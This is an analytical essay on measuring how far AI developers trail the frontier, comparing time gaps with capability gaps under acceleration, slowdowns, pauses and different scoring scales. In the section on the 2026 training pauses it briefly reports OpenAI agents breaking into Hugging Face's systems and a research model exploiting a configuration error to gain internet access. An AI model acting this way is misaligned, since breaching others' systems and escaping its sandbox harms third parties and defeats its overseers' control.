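Education researchers have made the same conversion for decades. They usually measure the effect of a teaching programme in standard deviations of test scores, which mean little to parents or ministers. Many therefore divide the effect by an average pupil's yearly gain and report the result as "months of learning".

Pupils' yearly gains fall steeply with age. *Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research* (Hill, Bloom, Black and Lipsey, 2008) reports how much American pupils improve each year on national tests. In reading, the average pupil gained about 1.5 standard deviations between kindergarten and first grade, 0.4 between fourth and fifth grade, and 0.06 in the last year of high school. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations therefore equals less than two months of progress at the first-grade rate, six months at the fifth-grade rate and more than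 three years at the twelfth-grade rate.

The three-year figure is wrong because it assumes that pupils had always learned at the twelfth-grade rate. A changing pace of progress produces the same kind of error in AI. In the year before, pupils gained about 0.19 standard deviations. The last year therefore accounts for 0.06 of the 0.2 and the year before for the remaining 0.14, so the average pupil had the lower score about 1.7 years earlier. Splitting the effect by year, as with a gap that spans a breakpoint, nearly halves the answer.

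In *Translating Standardized Effects of Education Programs Into More Interpretable Metrics* (2019), Matthew Baird and John Pane compared four ways of making effects easier to understand and rated conversion to years of learning the worst. They preferred percentile gains, which measure how far a typical pupil would climb in the ranking. Converting to years of learning means dividing by yearly growth, so the result grows without limit as yearly growth approaches zero. A programme with a modest effect on older pupils, whose scores grow slowly, can therefore appear to be worth several years of school.

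AI progress has instead sped up so far, so the same difference in points has converted into fewer months over time. If progress on a benchmark nearly stopped, an AI lead of a point or two on it would convert into years, as in the twelfth-grade results.

### Two years of progress in one

Statements about "years of progress" in AI are the counterpart of months of learning, and are easily mistaken for time gaps. METR's staff spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR summed this up as roughly two years of historical progress in one year, which is last year's gain divided by the old pace.

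Suppose a rival now has a model that equals Anthropic's best model of a year ago. By date matching, the rival is one year behind. Dividing the same capability gap by the old pace of progress gives 1.9 years. The larger figure fairly describes the gap in years of progress at the old pace, but nobody had a model at the rival's present level 1.9 years ago.

The choice of rate matters for small gaps too. In a forum comment on *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noted that two of Anthropic's unreleased models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points away from public models plotted on the same dates, and converted this into three weeks at the recent trend of 29 points a year. At the pace before October 2025, about 15 points a year (29 divided by the ratio of 1.9), the difference would be between five and six weeks.

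The evidence for this second acceleration is weaker than the evidence for the one in 2024. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 as METR varied its analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the main conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

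It is also unclear whether the pace rose or the scores made a single jump. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could support a jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Both may have happened, since dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. A 10-point lead that opened up entirely after Mythos would be worth about eight months if the old pace had resumed, five months under dprkay's mixture, and four months if the pace had nearly doubled.

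## What acceleration, slowdown and a pause do to each gap

When the pace of progress changes, the capability gap, the time gap or both must change, depending on the follower's own progress.

Let L(t) be the leader's score in month t, and suppose that the follower traces the same path τ months later. The follower's score is then L(t − τ), and the capability gap is

G(t) = L(t) − L(t − τ).

If the time gap stays fixed at τ months, the capability gap equals the points the leader gained in the last τ months, or τ times its average pace over that period. Each month, the newest month's gain is added to this total and the oldest month's gain is dropped. The capability gap therefore grows if the leader is improving faster than it was τ months ago, and shrinks if it is improving more slowly.

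Suppose instead that the follower always stays D points behind. The time gap is then D divided by the leader's average pace during that gap, so the faster the leader improves, the shorter the time gap.

On a chart, the first follower's line is the leader's line moved to the right, and the second follower's is the leader's line moved down. Both moves can produce the same line if the leader's line is straight, but not if it bends.

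Real followers rarely do exactly either. Let the leader gain r points a month now, let the follower gain f, and let m be the leader's pace back at the matching date, when it had the follower's present score. Then, each month,

capability gap changes by r − f points,

time gap changes by 1 − f/m months.

The 1 in the second line is the month that passes on the calendar, and f/m is how far the follower's progress moves the matching date forward. The leader's present pace, r, appears only in the first line, because the second line depends on the leader's pace at the matching date.

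So the point gap and the time gap can move in opposite directions for the same pair of models. If the leader gained 1 point a month at the matching date and gains 2 now, a follower gaining 1.5 falls another half point behind each month, while its time gap shrinks by half a month. After a slowdown, a follower can gain points on the leader while its time gap lengthens.

### A fixed lag on a frontier that moves in steps

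The formula for G(t) also works for a record that rises in jumps, but the result is uneven. The May 2026 edition of the ECI can be used to calculate the capability gap for an imaginary follower that is always exactly four months behind the frontier. On 20 February 2026 the leader was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 156.6, and four months earlier it had been GPT-5, at 150.0, so the gap was 6.6 points. By 20 March the gap was down to 4.2 points, because Gemini 3 Pro had been out for four months and the follower had matched its score. The gap was 3.5 points on 20 April and 5.2 on 23 April, when GPT-5.5 Pro came out.

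None of this movement reflects a change in the lag, and little of it reflects a change in the underlying pace. In one version of its test for acceleration, Epoch AI drew straight lines between successive records, partly so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. With the same smoothing, the imaginary follower's capability gap stays between about 4 and 5 points on all four dates. The smoothing requires the score of the next record, so it can only be done in hindsight. A two-point change in a capability gap of this size over a few weeks is almost no evidence for or against acceleration.

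### Straight lines

If the leader gains a steady 15 points a year, a follower that stays four months behind also stays 5 points behind, and vice versa.

If the pace now rises tenfold, to 150 points a year, the leader gains 12.5 points a month. For the first four months, the follower with the four-month lag still gains only 1.25 points a month, as the leader did four months earlier. The capability gap grows to about 16 points after one month and levels out at 50 after four. That is more than the roughly 41 ECI points that separate GPT-4, released in March 2023, from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released three and a half years later, in September 2026.

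The follower that keeps its 5-point gap ends up only 12 days behind. To keep that gap, it has to speed up tenfold on the same day as the leader, which is a strong assumption.

If the pace later drops back to 15 points a year, the lagging follower seems to catch up quickly. It still has four months of fast progress to go, so it closes 45 of the 50 points in that time, although its time gap never changes. The other follower's time gap grows from 12 days back to four months.

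The adjustment time depends on which gap is fixed. If the lag is fixed, the capability gap takes exactly one lag to settle, whether the pace rises or falls. If the capability gap is fixed, the time gap takes as long to settle as its own new length, because until then part of the capability gap still comes from progress at the old pace. With a 5-point capability gap and a starting pace of 15 points a year, the time gap settles in about 12 days if the pace rises tenfold, but would need 40 months if it falls to a tenth. Months after a slowdown, a published time gap may still mostly reflect the earlier, faster pace.

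The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and companies can easily use the results for training. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. A follower with a fixed lag in time could therefore have fallen further behind in points at programming while staying just as close at other work.

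### Growth by doubling

If METR's time horizon doubles every d months, a follower with a lag of τ months trails by a ratio of

leader / follower = 2^(τ/d).

With a four-month lag, the ratio is 1.5 if the horizon doubles every seven months and 2 if it doubles every four months. Seven months is close to METR's figure for the whole series since 2019, and four months is close to its figure for models from 2023 onwards.

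If the lag and the doubling time are constant, the ratio between the two horizons is constant too, but the difference in minutes grows. Suppose the leader's horizon is 60 minutes and doubles every four months. A follower four months behind has a horizon of 30 minutes. A year later the leader's horizon is 480 minutes and the follower's is 240, so the difference has grown from 30 minutes to 240. If the difference had stayed at 30 minutes, the follower would have been only 11 days behind by the end of that year.

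This path therefore counts as acceleration if the horizon is measured in minutes, because it gains more minutes each month, but not if it is measured in doublings, because it gains the same number every month. On a scale of doublings, acceleration means a shorter doubling time. When the doubling time falls from seven months to four, the ratio for a four-month lag rises from 1.5 to 2, and the time gap for a follower that holds the ratio at 1.5 shrinks from four months to 2.3. In one of the curves that Epoch AI fitted, the logarithm of the horizon itself grows exponentially. The doubling time then keeps falling, so a fixed lag would mean an ever larger ratio.

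A slowdown could come from a shortage of computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the horizon as depending on computing power and on better algorithms, which researchers find through experiments that also need computing power. In this model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power, so if computing power grew half as fast, a doubling time of four months would become eight. The ratio for a four-month lag would then fall from 2 to 1.4, and a twofold lead would equal eight months instead of four.

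The outcome depends on when the shortage reaches the follower. If it reaches everyone on the same date, the leader and follower slow down together, so the ratio stays at 2 and the time gap lengthens. The ratio falls only if the follower continues at the old rate for another four months.

The proportionality also assumes that a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing much more hardware, is impossible. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* itself describes this assumption as contestable. If such a singularity were possible, slower growth in computing power would not necessarily slow AI progress proportionally.

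### Growth towards a finite date

A hyperbola accelerates more sharply than an exponential curve. In its simplest form,

L(t) = 1/(T − t),

where T is a fixed date. The score doubles when the time left until T halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Epoch AI calls this curve a "singularity" model, since it goes to infinity at T.

For a follower τ months behind,

leader / follower = (T − t + τ)/(T − t) = 1 + τ/(T − t).

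Twelve months before T, a leader with a four-month lead scores 1.33 times as high as the follower. The ratio rises to 2 at four months before T and to 5 at one month. The difference grows even faster. If the score is 100 divided by the months remaining until T, the leader is ahead by 2 points at twelve months, 12.5 at four months and 80 at one month.

To hold the ratio at 1.33, a follower has to keep its time gap at a third of the time left until T. The gap has to be four months when T is a year away and ten days when T is a month away.

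No real score can become infinite, so the formula must fail somewhere before T. It is useful before that point, where a hyperbola and an exponential curve can fit the same past scores about equally well but have different consequences for a lead. A four-month lag always means the same ratio between the leader's and follower's scores on the exponential curve, but on the hyperbola that ratio is small for most of the record and very large at the end.

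### Growth towards a ceiling

Scores can also rise quickly at first and then level off below a maximum, as the percentage of right answers on a single benchmark does. A simple curve of this kind is

L(t) = 1 − e^(−kt),

where the ceiling is 1 and k sets how quickly the leader approaches it. The distance still to go is 1 − L = e^(−kt). Substituting the follower's date gives a capability gap of

G = (1 − L) × (e^(kτ) − 1).

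If the lag is fixed, the last factor is constant. The capability gap is then proportional to the leader's distance from the ceiling, so it shrinks toward zero as the leader approaches it.

For a fixed capability gap D, the leader's score one time gap ago was L − D, when its remaining distance was 1 − L + D. The remaining distance shrinks by a factor of e^(kx) over x months. Solving for x gives

time gap = (1/k) × ln(1 + D/(1 − L)),

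which grows without limit as L approaches 1.

Suppose scores have a ceiling of 100 points and the leader covers half of the remaining distance every year. When the leader is at 50, a follower four months behind is at 37, a gap of 13 points. Three years later, with the follower still four months behind, the leader is at about 94 and the gap is 1.6 points. If the gap had stayed at 13 points, the follower's time gap would have grown from four months to seven after one year, twelve after two and more than nineteen after three.

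A capability gap can also grow and then shrink. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) models a leader and a "meek" follower that both start with a training budget of $1,000. The leader's computing power then grows 3.6-fold a year, while the follower's budget stays the same. The paper measures capability by training loss, the size of a model's prediction errors on its training data. The leader's loss falls faster at first, but each further increase in computing power lowers it by less, and the difference between the two models' losses eventually shrinks.

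Measured in time, such a follower never catches up. The leader's computing power keeps multiplying relative to the follower's, so the time since the leader had the follower's current loss keeps growing, even as the difference in loss shrinks. The same model could therefore be used to argue for optimism about small developers, by citing the capability gap, or for pessimism, by citing the time gap.

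It is uncertain how relevant this path is to overall AI capability. Epoch AI found acceleration by comparing eight curves, but none of them has a ceiling, so the comparison didn't test whether progress is levelling off. Judging by the scores, an early approach to a ceiling is unlikely on the ECI, where the pace rose in 2024 and has stayed higher since.

### A leader that stops

A pause is the most extreme slowdown. Suppose the leader gains one point a month, reaches 12 points in month 12 and stops there. The follower is four months behind and keeps gaining one point a month.

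| Month | Leader | Follower | Capability gap | Month when the leader had the follower's score | Backward-looking time gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 months |
| 13 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 4 months |
| 14 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 4 months |
| 15 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 11 | 4 months |
| 16 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | level |

By month 14 the follower has closed half of the capability gap, but the backward-looking time gap is still four months. This is because the follower is retracing the leader's progress from months 8 to 12, when the leader was still moving at full speed. The two are level in month 16, though an analyst who counts from the first date on which the leader had 12 points would still report a four-month gap.

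The time gap thus gives no warning of the follower's arrival. Anyone monitoring a leader that has stopped has to watch the capability gap.

If the leader stops for only two months, it resumes from 12 points in month 14. By then the capability gap has fallen to 2 points, and it stays there if the follower keeps its pace. The time gap also falls, from four months to two, but only after month 16, when the follower passes the 12 points where the leader stopped. A pause therefore changes the time gap one full lag after it begins, which here is two months after it ends.

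If the follower instead depends on the leader, for instance by learning from its models, it runs out of things to copy in month 16 and also stalls for two months. By month 18 the leader has 16 points and the follower has 12, so the gap is back to its original 4 points.

### Which gap grows when

Every row below starts from a four-month time gap. The last two columns rest on different assumptions about the follower. Whether a real follower keeps a fixed lag is a separate empirical question.

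| Leader's path | Assumption about the leader | If the follower stays four months behind | If the follower keeps the same capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Gains 15 points a year throughout | Capability gap stays at 5 points | Time gap stays at 4 months |
| Faster straight line | Pace rises from 15 to 150 points a year | Capability gap grows from 5 points to 50 | Time gap shrinks from 4 months to 12 days |
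| Exponential, in minutes | Horizon doubles every 4 months, from 60 minutes to 480 | Difference grows from 30 minutes to 240, ratio stays at 2 | With a fixed 30-minute difference, time gap shrinks from 4 months to 11 days |
| Exponential, speeding up | Doubling time falls from 7 months to 4 | Ratio grows from 1.5 to 2 | With a fixed ratio, time gap shrinks from 4 months to 2.3 |
| Exponential, slowing down | Doubling time rises from 4 months to 8 | Ratio shrinks from 2 to 1.4 | With a fixed ratio, time gap grows from 4 months to 8 |
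| Hyperbolic | Score is 1/(T − t), from twelve months before T to one month before | Ratio grows from 1.33 to 5 | With a fixed ratio, time gap shrinks from 4 months to 10 days |
| Levelling off | Covers half of the distance to 100 each year, from 50 to about 94 | Capability gap shrinks from 13 points to 1.6 | Time gap grows from 4 months to more than 19 |
| Halt | Gains 1 point a month, then stops | Capability gap shrinks from 4 points to 0 in four months | Follower has stopped too, and time gap grows by a month every month |

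### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused part of its training twice in 2026, and both pauses have ended. The first followed an incident in July in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week stop to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that this run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experiments were still waiting.

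The second pause came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying the pause had begun 11 days earlier.

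The evidence doesn't support subtracting about three and a half weeks from OpenAI's lead on the basis of these dates. In the example, the leader makes no progress during the halt in months 12 to 14, whereas OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations while its largest run waited. Some loss is likely, because OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't say how large the loss was in months or points.

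Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after postponing GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety criteria. Nobody outside the company knows when a model that good would have come out without the pauses. The frontier is the best model from any developer, so a pause at one company stops it from advancing only if no rival sets a new record in the meantime.

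A delay at Anthropic shows that the length of a pause can be very different from how far the company falls behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

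Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The model from the AI Futures Project, where he works on AI forecasts, puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Delaying the pretraining run differs from a true halt mainly because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. At 14 ECI points a year, six weeks of lost progress would equal 1.6 points, and three days about 0.1. The estimate comes from a model of future AI research, not a measurement, but it is a reason not to read Amodei's six weeks as six weeks of lead.

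Other restrictions may cause delays longer than their stated length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for legal speed limits on the use of AI to improve AI. One form would bar companies from using a much more capable new model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that such a rule, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The delays add up because the wait recurs with each better model. He stresses that both estimates are highly uncertain.

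Holding back a finished model is a different kind of pause, because it stops the public record but not the work inside the company. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a techtrenches.dev commentary critical of Anthropic, Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by keeping Mythos back from February to June. This is a direct claim that Anthropic lost some of its lead, but it comes from the company and gives no figure for the loss. The commentary also notes that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original and new dates of the postponed pretraining run.

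Outsiders won't see any such loss in a backward-looking time gap for months. A follower four to six months behind the frontier will reach the frontier's August and September 2026 level between December 2026 and March 2027, and only then will the matching date fall in the period of OpenAI's pauses. The effect could appear later still, because a training run that starts late delays models that would have come out months afterwards.

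## Why the size of a gap depends on the scale and the time gap does not

A time gap found by date matching depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same on every scale that ranks the models in the same order. A capability gap depends on the distances between scores, so changing the scale can change the size of the gap and can turn a shrinking gap into a growing one.

The proof is short. Let g be any relabelling that keeps the order of the scores, so that a higher score always gets a higher label. If L(d) is the frontier's score on date d and s is the follower's score, then

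L(d) ≥ s exactly when g(L(d)) ≥ g(s).

The first date on which the leader reached or passed the follower's score is therefore the same on both scales, and so is the number of days since then. Equal scores stay equal, so the other common rule, which uses the last date before the leader pulled ahead, also gives the same answer on both scales. The capability gap, however, changes from L − s to g(L) − g(s), which can be any positive number depending on g.

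The table shows a real case from the spring of 2026, with scores from the May edition of Epoch AI's index (ECI). The second scale relabels those scores so that GPT-5 gets 100 and the number doubles with every 5 ECI points. It uses 5 points because that increase once corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

| Date | Leader | Best open-weight model | Gap in ECI points | Gap on the doubling scale | Time gap |
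|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6) | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 8.4 | 173 | 197 days |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | 7.8 | 241 | 156 days |

In those two months the capability gap shrank by 7% in ECI points and grew by 39% on the doubling scale. The time gap fell by 41 days on both scales.

This kind of disagreement is always possible when both leader and follower have improved. The change in the gap is the leader's gain minus the follower's gain. Any part of the scale that both of them crossed cancels out, leaving a higher stretch that only the leader crossed and a lower stretch that only the follower crossed. The gap grows on a scale that makes the higher stretch longer than the lower one, and shrinks on a scale that makes it shorter. All scales agree only if one of them stood still or got worse. So a claim that the capability gap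 is growing usually depends on the choice of scale, unlike a claim that the time gap is growing.

### Percentages near the ceiling

The percentage of tasks solved can't exceed 100, so good models bunch together at the top of an old test. Odds have no such limit. The results that CAISI published for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro look very different in the two units:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of odds |
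|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% | 33 | 4.4 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 96% | 3 | 4.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% | 6 | 2.7 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 74% | 5 | 1.3 |

Measured as an odds ratio, a 3-point gap on the mathematics test is nearly as large as a 33-point gap on abstract reasoning. The two science tests have almost the same gap in percentage points, but the odds ratio is twice as large on the test where both models score higher.

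Converting scores to odds removes the compression but magnifies the noise. The mathematics scores are rounded to whole percentages, and because of rounding alone, the odds ratio could be anywhere from 2.4 to 9.4. On another mathematics test, OTIS-AIME-2025, GPT-5.5 scored 100%, which corresponds to infinite odds.

Date matching gives the same answer in percentages and in odds, but it is still unreliable near the maximum score. If two models both score 100%, the test can't rank them, and just below that their order depends on a handful of questions. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in designing a test of 1,000 questions. If the questions are similar in difficulty, the test distinguishes models well, but only over a narrow range of ability. Varying the difficulty widely extends that range but leaves few questions at each level, so the results are noisy.

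Mistakes in a test can also put its real ceiling below 100%. *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, cites a review that found invalid questions in nine widely used benchmarks, at rates from 2% to 42%. On a test with many such questions, the last few points may measure agreement with a faulty answer key.

### 2.7% and eight months

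The same chapter concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Two months later, CAISI put the best Chinese model it had tested eight months behind. Most of the apparent contradiction comes from measuring one gap in percent and the other in months.

Stanford HAI took its figure from the Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. The votes produce ratings like those in chess. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of 1,464.

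That percentage doesn't measure capability meaningfully, because the zero of the rating scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the lead to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%, without changing any predicted votes. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, so the same calculation would give GPT-5.5 a 57.5% lead. On the vote-based scale, even very unequal models look close when compared this way. In May 2023, GPT-4 led Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight model, by 15.2%.

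The 39-point gap is easier to interpret. If Arena points follow the chess convention, in which 400 points mean tenfold odds, voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The best American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, a gain of 98 points in 13 months. At that average pace, gaining 39 points takes about five months. This estimate is rough because it divides the gap by an average rate, while the record rose in jumps, but it is much closer to eight months than one would expect from "2.7%".

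The remaining difference comes from the tests, the models and the dates. Claude Opus 4.6 was 39 points ahead of the best Chinese model on the Arena, and 199 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer Chinese model, in CAISI's evaluation. Even if 400 points mean tenfold odds on both scales, the Arena measures the odds of winning a vote and CAISI measures the odds of solving a task. A voter may see no difference between two good answers to an easy request, while CAISI's suite includes long software and hacking tasks that the weaker model often fails. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that some developers have adapted their models to the Arena. The leaderboard is therefore evidence that people like using the best American and Chinese models about equally, but only weak evidence that the models are equally capable of difficult work.

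### Minutes and doublings

Changing the scale has the largest effect on gaps in task length. METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later. That increase of 426 minutes is larger than all earlier progress in AI, which totaled 293 minutes. On a doubling scale, however, the increase was 1.3 doublings, compared with more than six between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

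Both descriptions are correct. Minutes are more useful for judging how long a job the model can take on, while doublings are better for studying the trend because they make it nearly a straight line. A follower's time gap is the same in both units.

### Where the invariance ends

Some procedures that look like date matching use the distances between scores as well as their order. One of the dates given earlier for Kimi K2.6, 24 September 2025, came from drawing a straight line between the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On the doubling scale, the same method gives 18 September, which lengthens the time gap from 208 days to 214. CAISI's fitted trend lines and Epoch's older average over ECI levels also depend on the scale. An average over days does not depend on the scale if each day's gap comes from a rule that uses only the order of the scores.

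Rate division gives the same time gap after a change of zero or unit, but not after a nonlinear change of scale. If every score is multiplied by ten, the gap and the pace both become ten times as large, so their quotient stays the same. But suppose the leader's time horizon doubles every four months and has just reached 480 minutes, while the follower's is 240. Measured in doublings, the gap is one and the time gap is four months. Date matching gives the same result, because the leader was at 240 minutes four months ago. Measured in minutes, the gap is 240, and the time gap depends on which pace is used. The leader's current pace of 83 minutes a month gives 2.9 months, while its average pace of 35 minutes a month over the past year gives 6.9 months.

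A more serious limit is that the time gap is independent of the scale only for a given ranking of the models, and another set of tests may rank them differently. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience by 74% to 72% but lost on hacking challenges by 32% to 46%. Date matching against Claude Opus 4.6 would show no lag on the first test and a lag of at least two and a half months on the second. An index has to weight such results, and relabelling the scale cannot convert one set of weights into another.

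Such differences between models are partly systematic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves locating images on a map, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The weights given to benchmarks can also be arbitrary. According to the paper, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index, even if every model's answers stayed the same.

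New editions of the ECI also do more than relabel scores, but they often preserve the order of the models around the follower. The September edition widened Kimi K2.6's capability gap but still placed it between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so its time gap at release remained 153 days among the five models followed here.

Date matching does not depend on the scale because it ignores the size of every improvement. A follower can be four months behind whether it scores a few percentage points lower on an old test or cannot do a kind of work that the leader can. Finding out what the leader gained in those months requires a measure of capability, which brings back all the problems of choosing one.

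### Are index points equal steps?

Calling one capability gap "twice as large" as another assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI makes this assumption about the ECI when it treats a steeper trend in the index as a sign of faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers some support for the assumption. Its scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, at least within families of models built by the same recipe. They also rise in a straight line with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, with a correlation that accounts for 85% of the variation among the models compared. The scores were calculated without using either quantity, so the method didn't guarantee these relationships.

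The straight lines show that the index is a good stand-in for the logarithms of computing power and task length, but they can't establish whether a tenfold increase in either one always represents the same amount of capability.

Benchmark results can't determine the unit of an ability scale. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this unit is as arbitrary as the scale's zero. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a deeper dispute. Some researchers hold that statements about odds give test scores a proper unit, while others reply that any order-preserving transformation of the abilities produces an equally valid model.

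CAISI's simple formula makes the second position concrete. Replace each ability θ by A = e^θ and each difficulty δ by B = e^δ. The probability of success, σ(θ − δ), then becomes

p = A / (A + B).

Both versions of the scale predict the same results on every task, so no test result could show which is right. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points on the first scale and has 14 times its score on the second. If both models then gained the same number of points on the first scale, the gap would stay constant on that scale but grow on the second.

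The choice of curve matters for the same reason. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares its S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The two fit almost equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores. But on the straight line, a rise from 50% to 60% on a benchmark is a slightly bigger step than a rise from 90% to 98%, while on the S-shaped curve the second step is about four times as big as the first.

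The scale is least certain at the top, where the leading models are. According to the paper, its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have scored well on them yet. To test how much its results depend on the choice of benchmarks, the paper reran its analysis 100 times, dropping some at random each time. In 95% of the trials, the frontier advanced by between 0.43 and 0.64 of the paper's units a year. But every trial used the same type of curve, so the trials don't show whether the steps on the scale are equal.

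Comparing gaps in ECI points seems reasonable when the gaps lie close together on the scale, such as two gaps measured a few months apart in the same edition. The claim that an 8-point gap in 2026 represents the same difference in capability as an 8-point gap in 2023 rests mainly on convention.

### Units with a meaning outside the index

Analysts can avoid some of this by expressing a gap in a unit that means something by itself. The 8 points between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026 convert roughly as follows:

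| Unit | What equal steps mean | 8 ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of success | The same multiplication of the odds | 1.9 times on WeirdML, 5.4 times on ARC-AGI |
| Training compute | The same multiplication of computing power, with methods held fixed | about 7 times |
| Length of task | The same multiplication of human working time | about 3 times |
| Output or money | The same number of dollars | no known conversion |

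A ratio of odds has a clear meaning for a particular task, but only CAISI's simpler model assumes that the ratio is the same for every task. Its practical importance depends on the starting success rate and the consequences of failure. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, multiplying its odds by ten cuts the average number of attempts per success from 100 to 11, which is a large advantage for anyone who can easily check the results and try again. The same increase from a success rate of 90% saves almost no attempts, but it cuts failures from 10% to about 1%, which matters a great deal if one failure reveals an attack or crashes a system.

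The compute figure comes from the slope k that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated for three families of Meta's Llama models, where

ratio of computing power = e^(gap / k).

On the paper's original scale, 8 ECI points are about 0.34 units and the average k is 0.168, which gives a factor of 7 in computing power. Individual families give factors from 5 to 16. This unit is directly relevant to power, since computing power costs money and governments can restrict chip sales. However, it measures how much more computing power would be needed to close the gap with unchanged methods, not how much either side used. By this formula, GPT-5's lead of 1.8 ECI points over Kimi K2.5 equals a factor of only 1.6, while Epoch's estimates of their training computing power, which are speculative for GPT-5, differ by a factor of 11. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later, and better methods, or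 learning from other models' outputs, could have made up much of the difference.

Task length has a real zero and a familiar unit, and employers already pay for work by the hour. How much a lead in task length matters for power depends on how long the important jobs are. If a hacking operation takes a skilled person eight hours, a model with a three-hour horizon may need human help that a model with a nine-hour horizon doesn't. If both horizons are well above or well below the length of the important jobs, the same threefold lead may make little difference. The horizons are also measured at a 50% success rate on METR's mostly technical tasks, so they don't necessarily apply to management, persuasion or physical work.

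Money is the scale closest to what a developer can do with a lead, because a dollar buys the same things whichever model earned it. It is also the furthest from capability, because revenue depends on prices, customers and regulation, and an unreleased model may earn nothing. Cost per task is easier to measure. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a lower-priced American model with a similar overall score, and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. When both models can do the work, the cheaper one lets its owner run more copies on the same budget. But CAISI counted only tasks that both models had solved, so the comparison leaves out tasks that only a stronger model can do, where a follower can't make up the difference by being cheaper.

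## How long until the follower reaches the leader's present level

OpenAI released its closed model o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, released 4.3 months later on 20 January 2025, matched it on several benchmarks. Those 4.3 months are the backward-looking time gap at R1's release, because closed models had reached R1's level that much earlier. They are also the forward-looking time gap at o1-preview's release, because open-weight models took that long to reach o1-preview's level.

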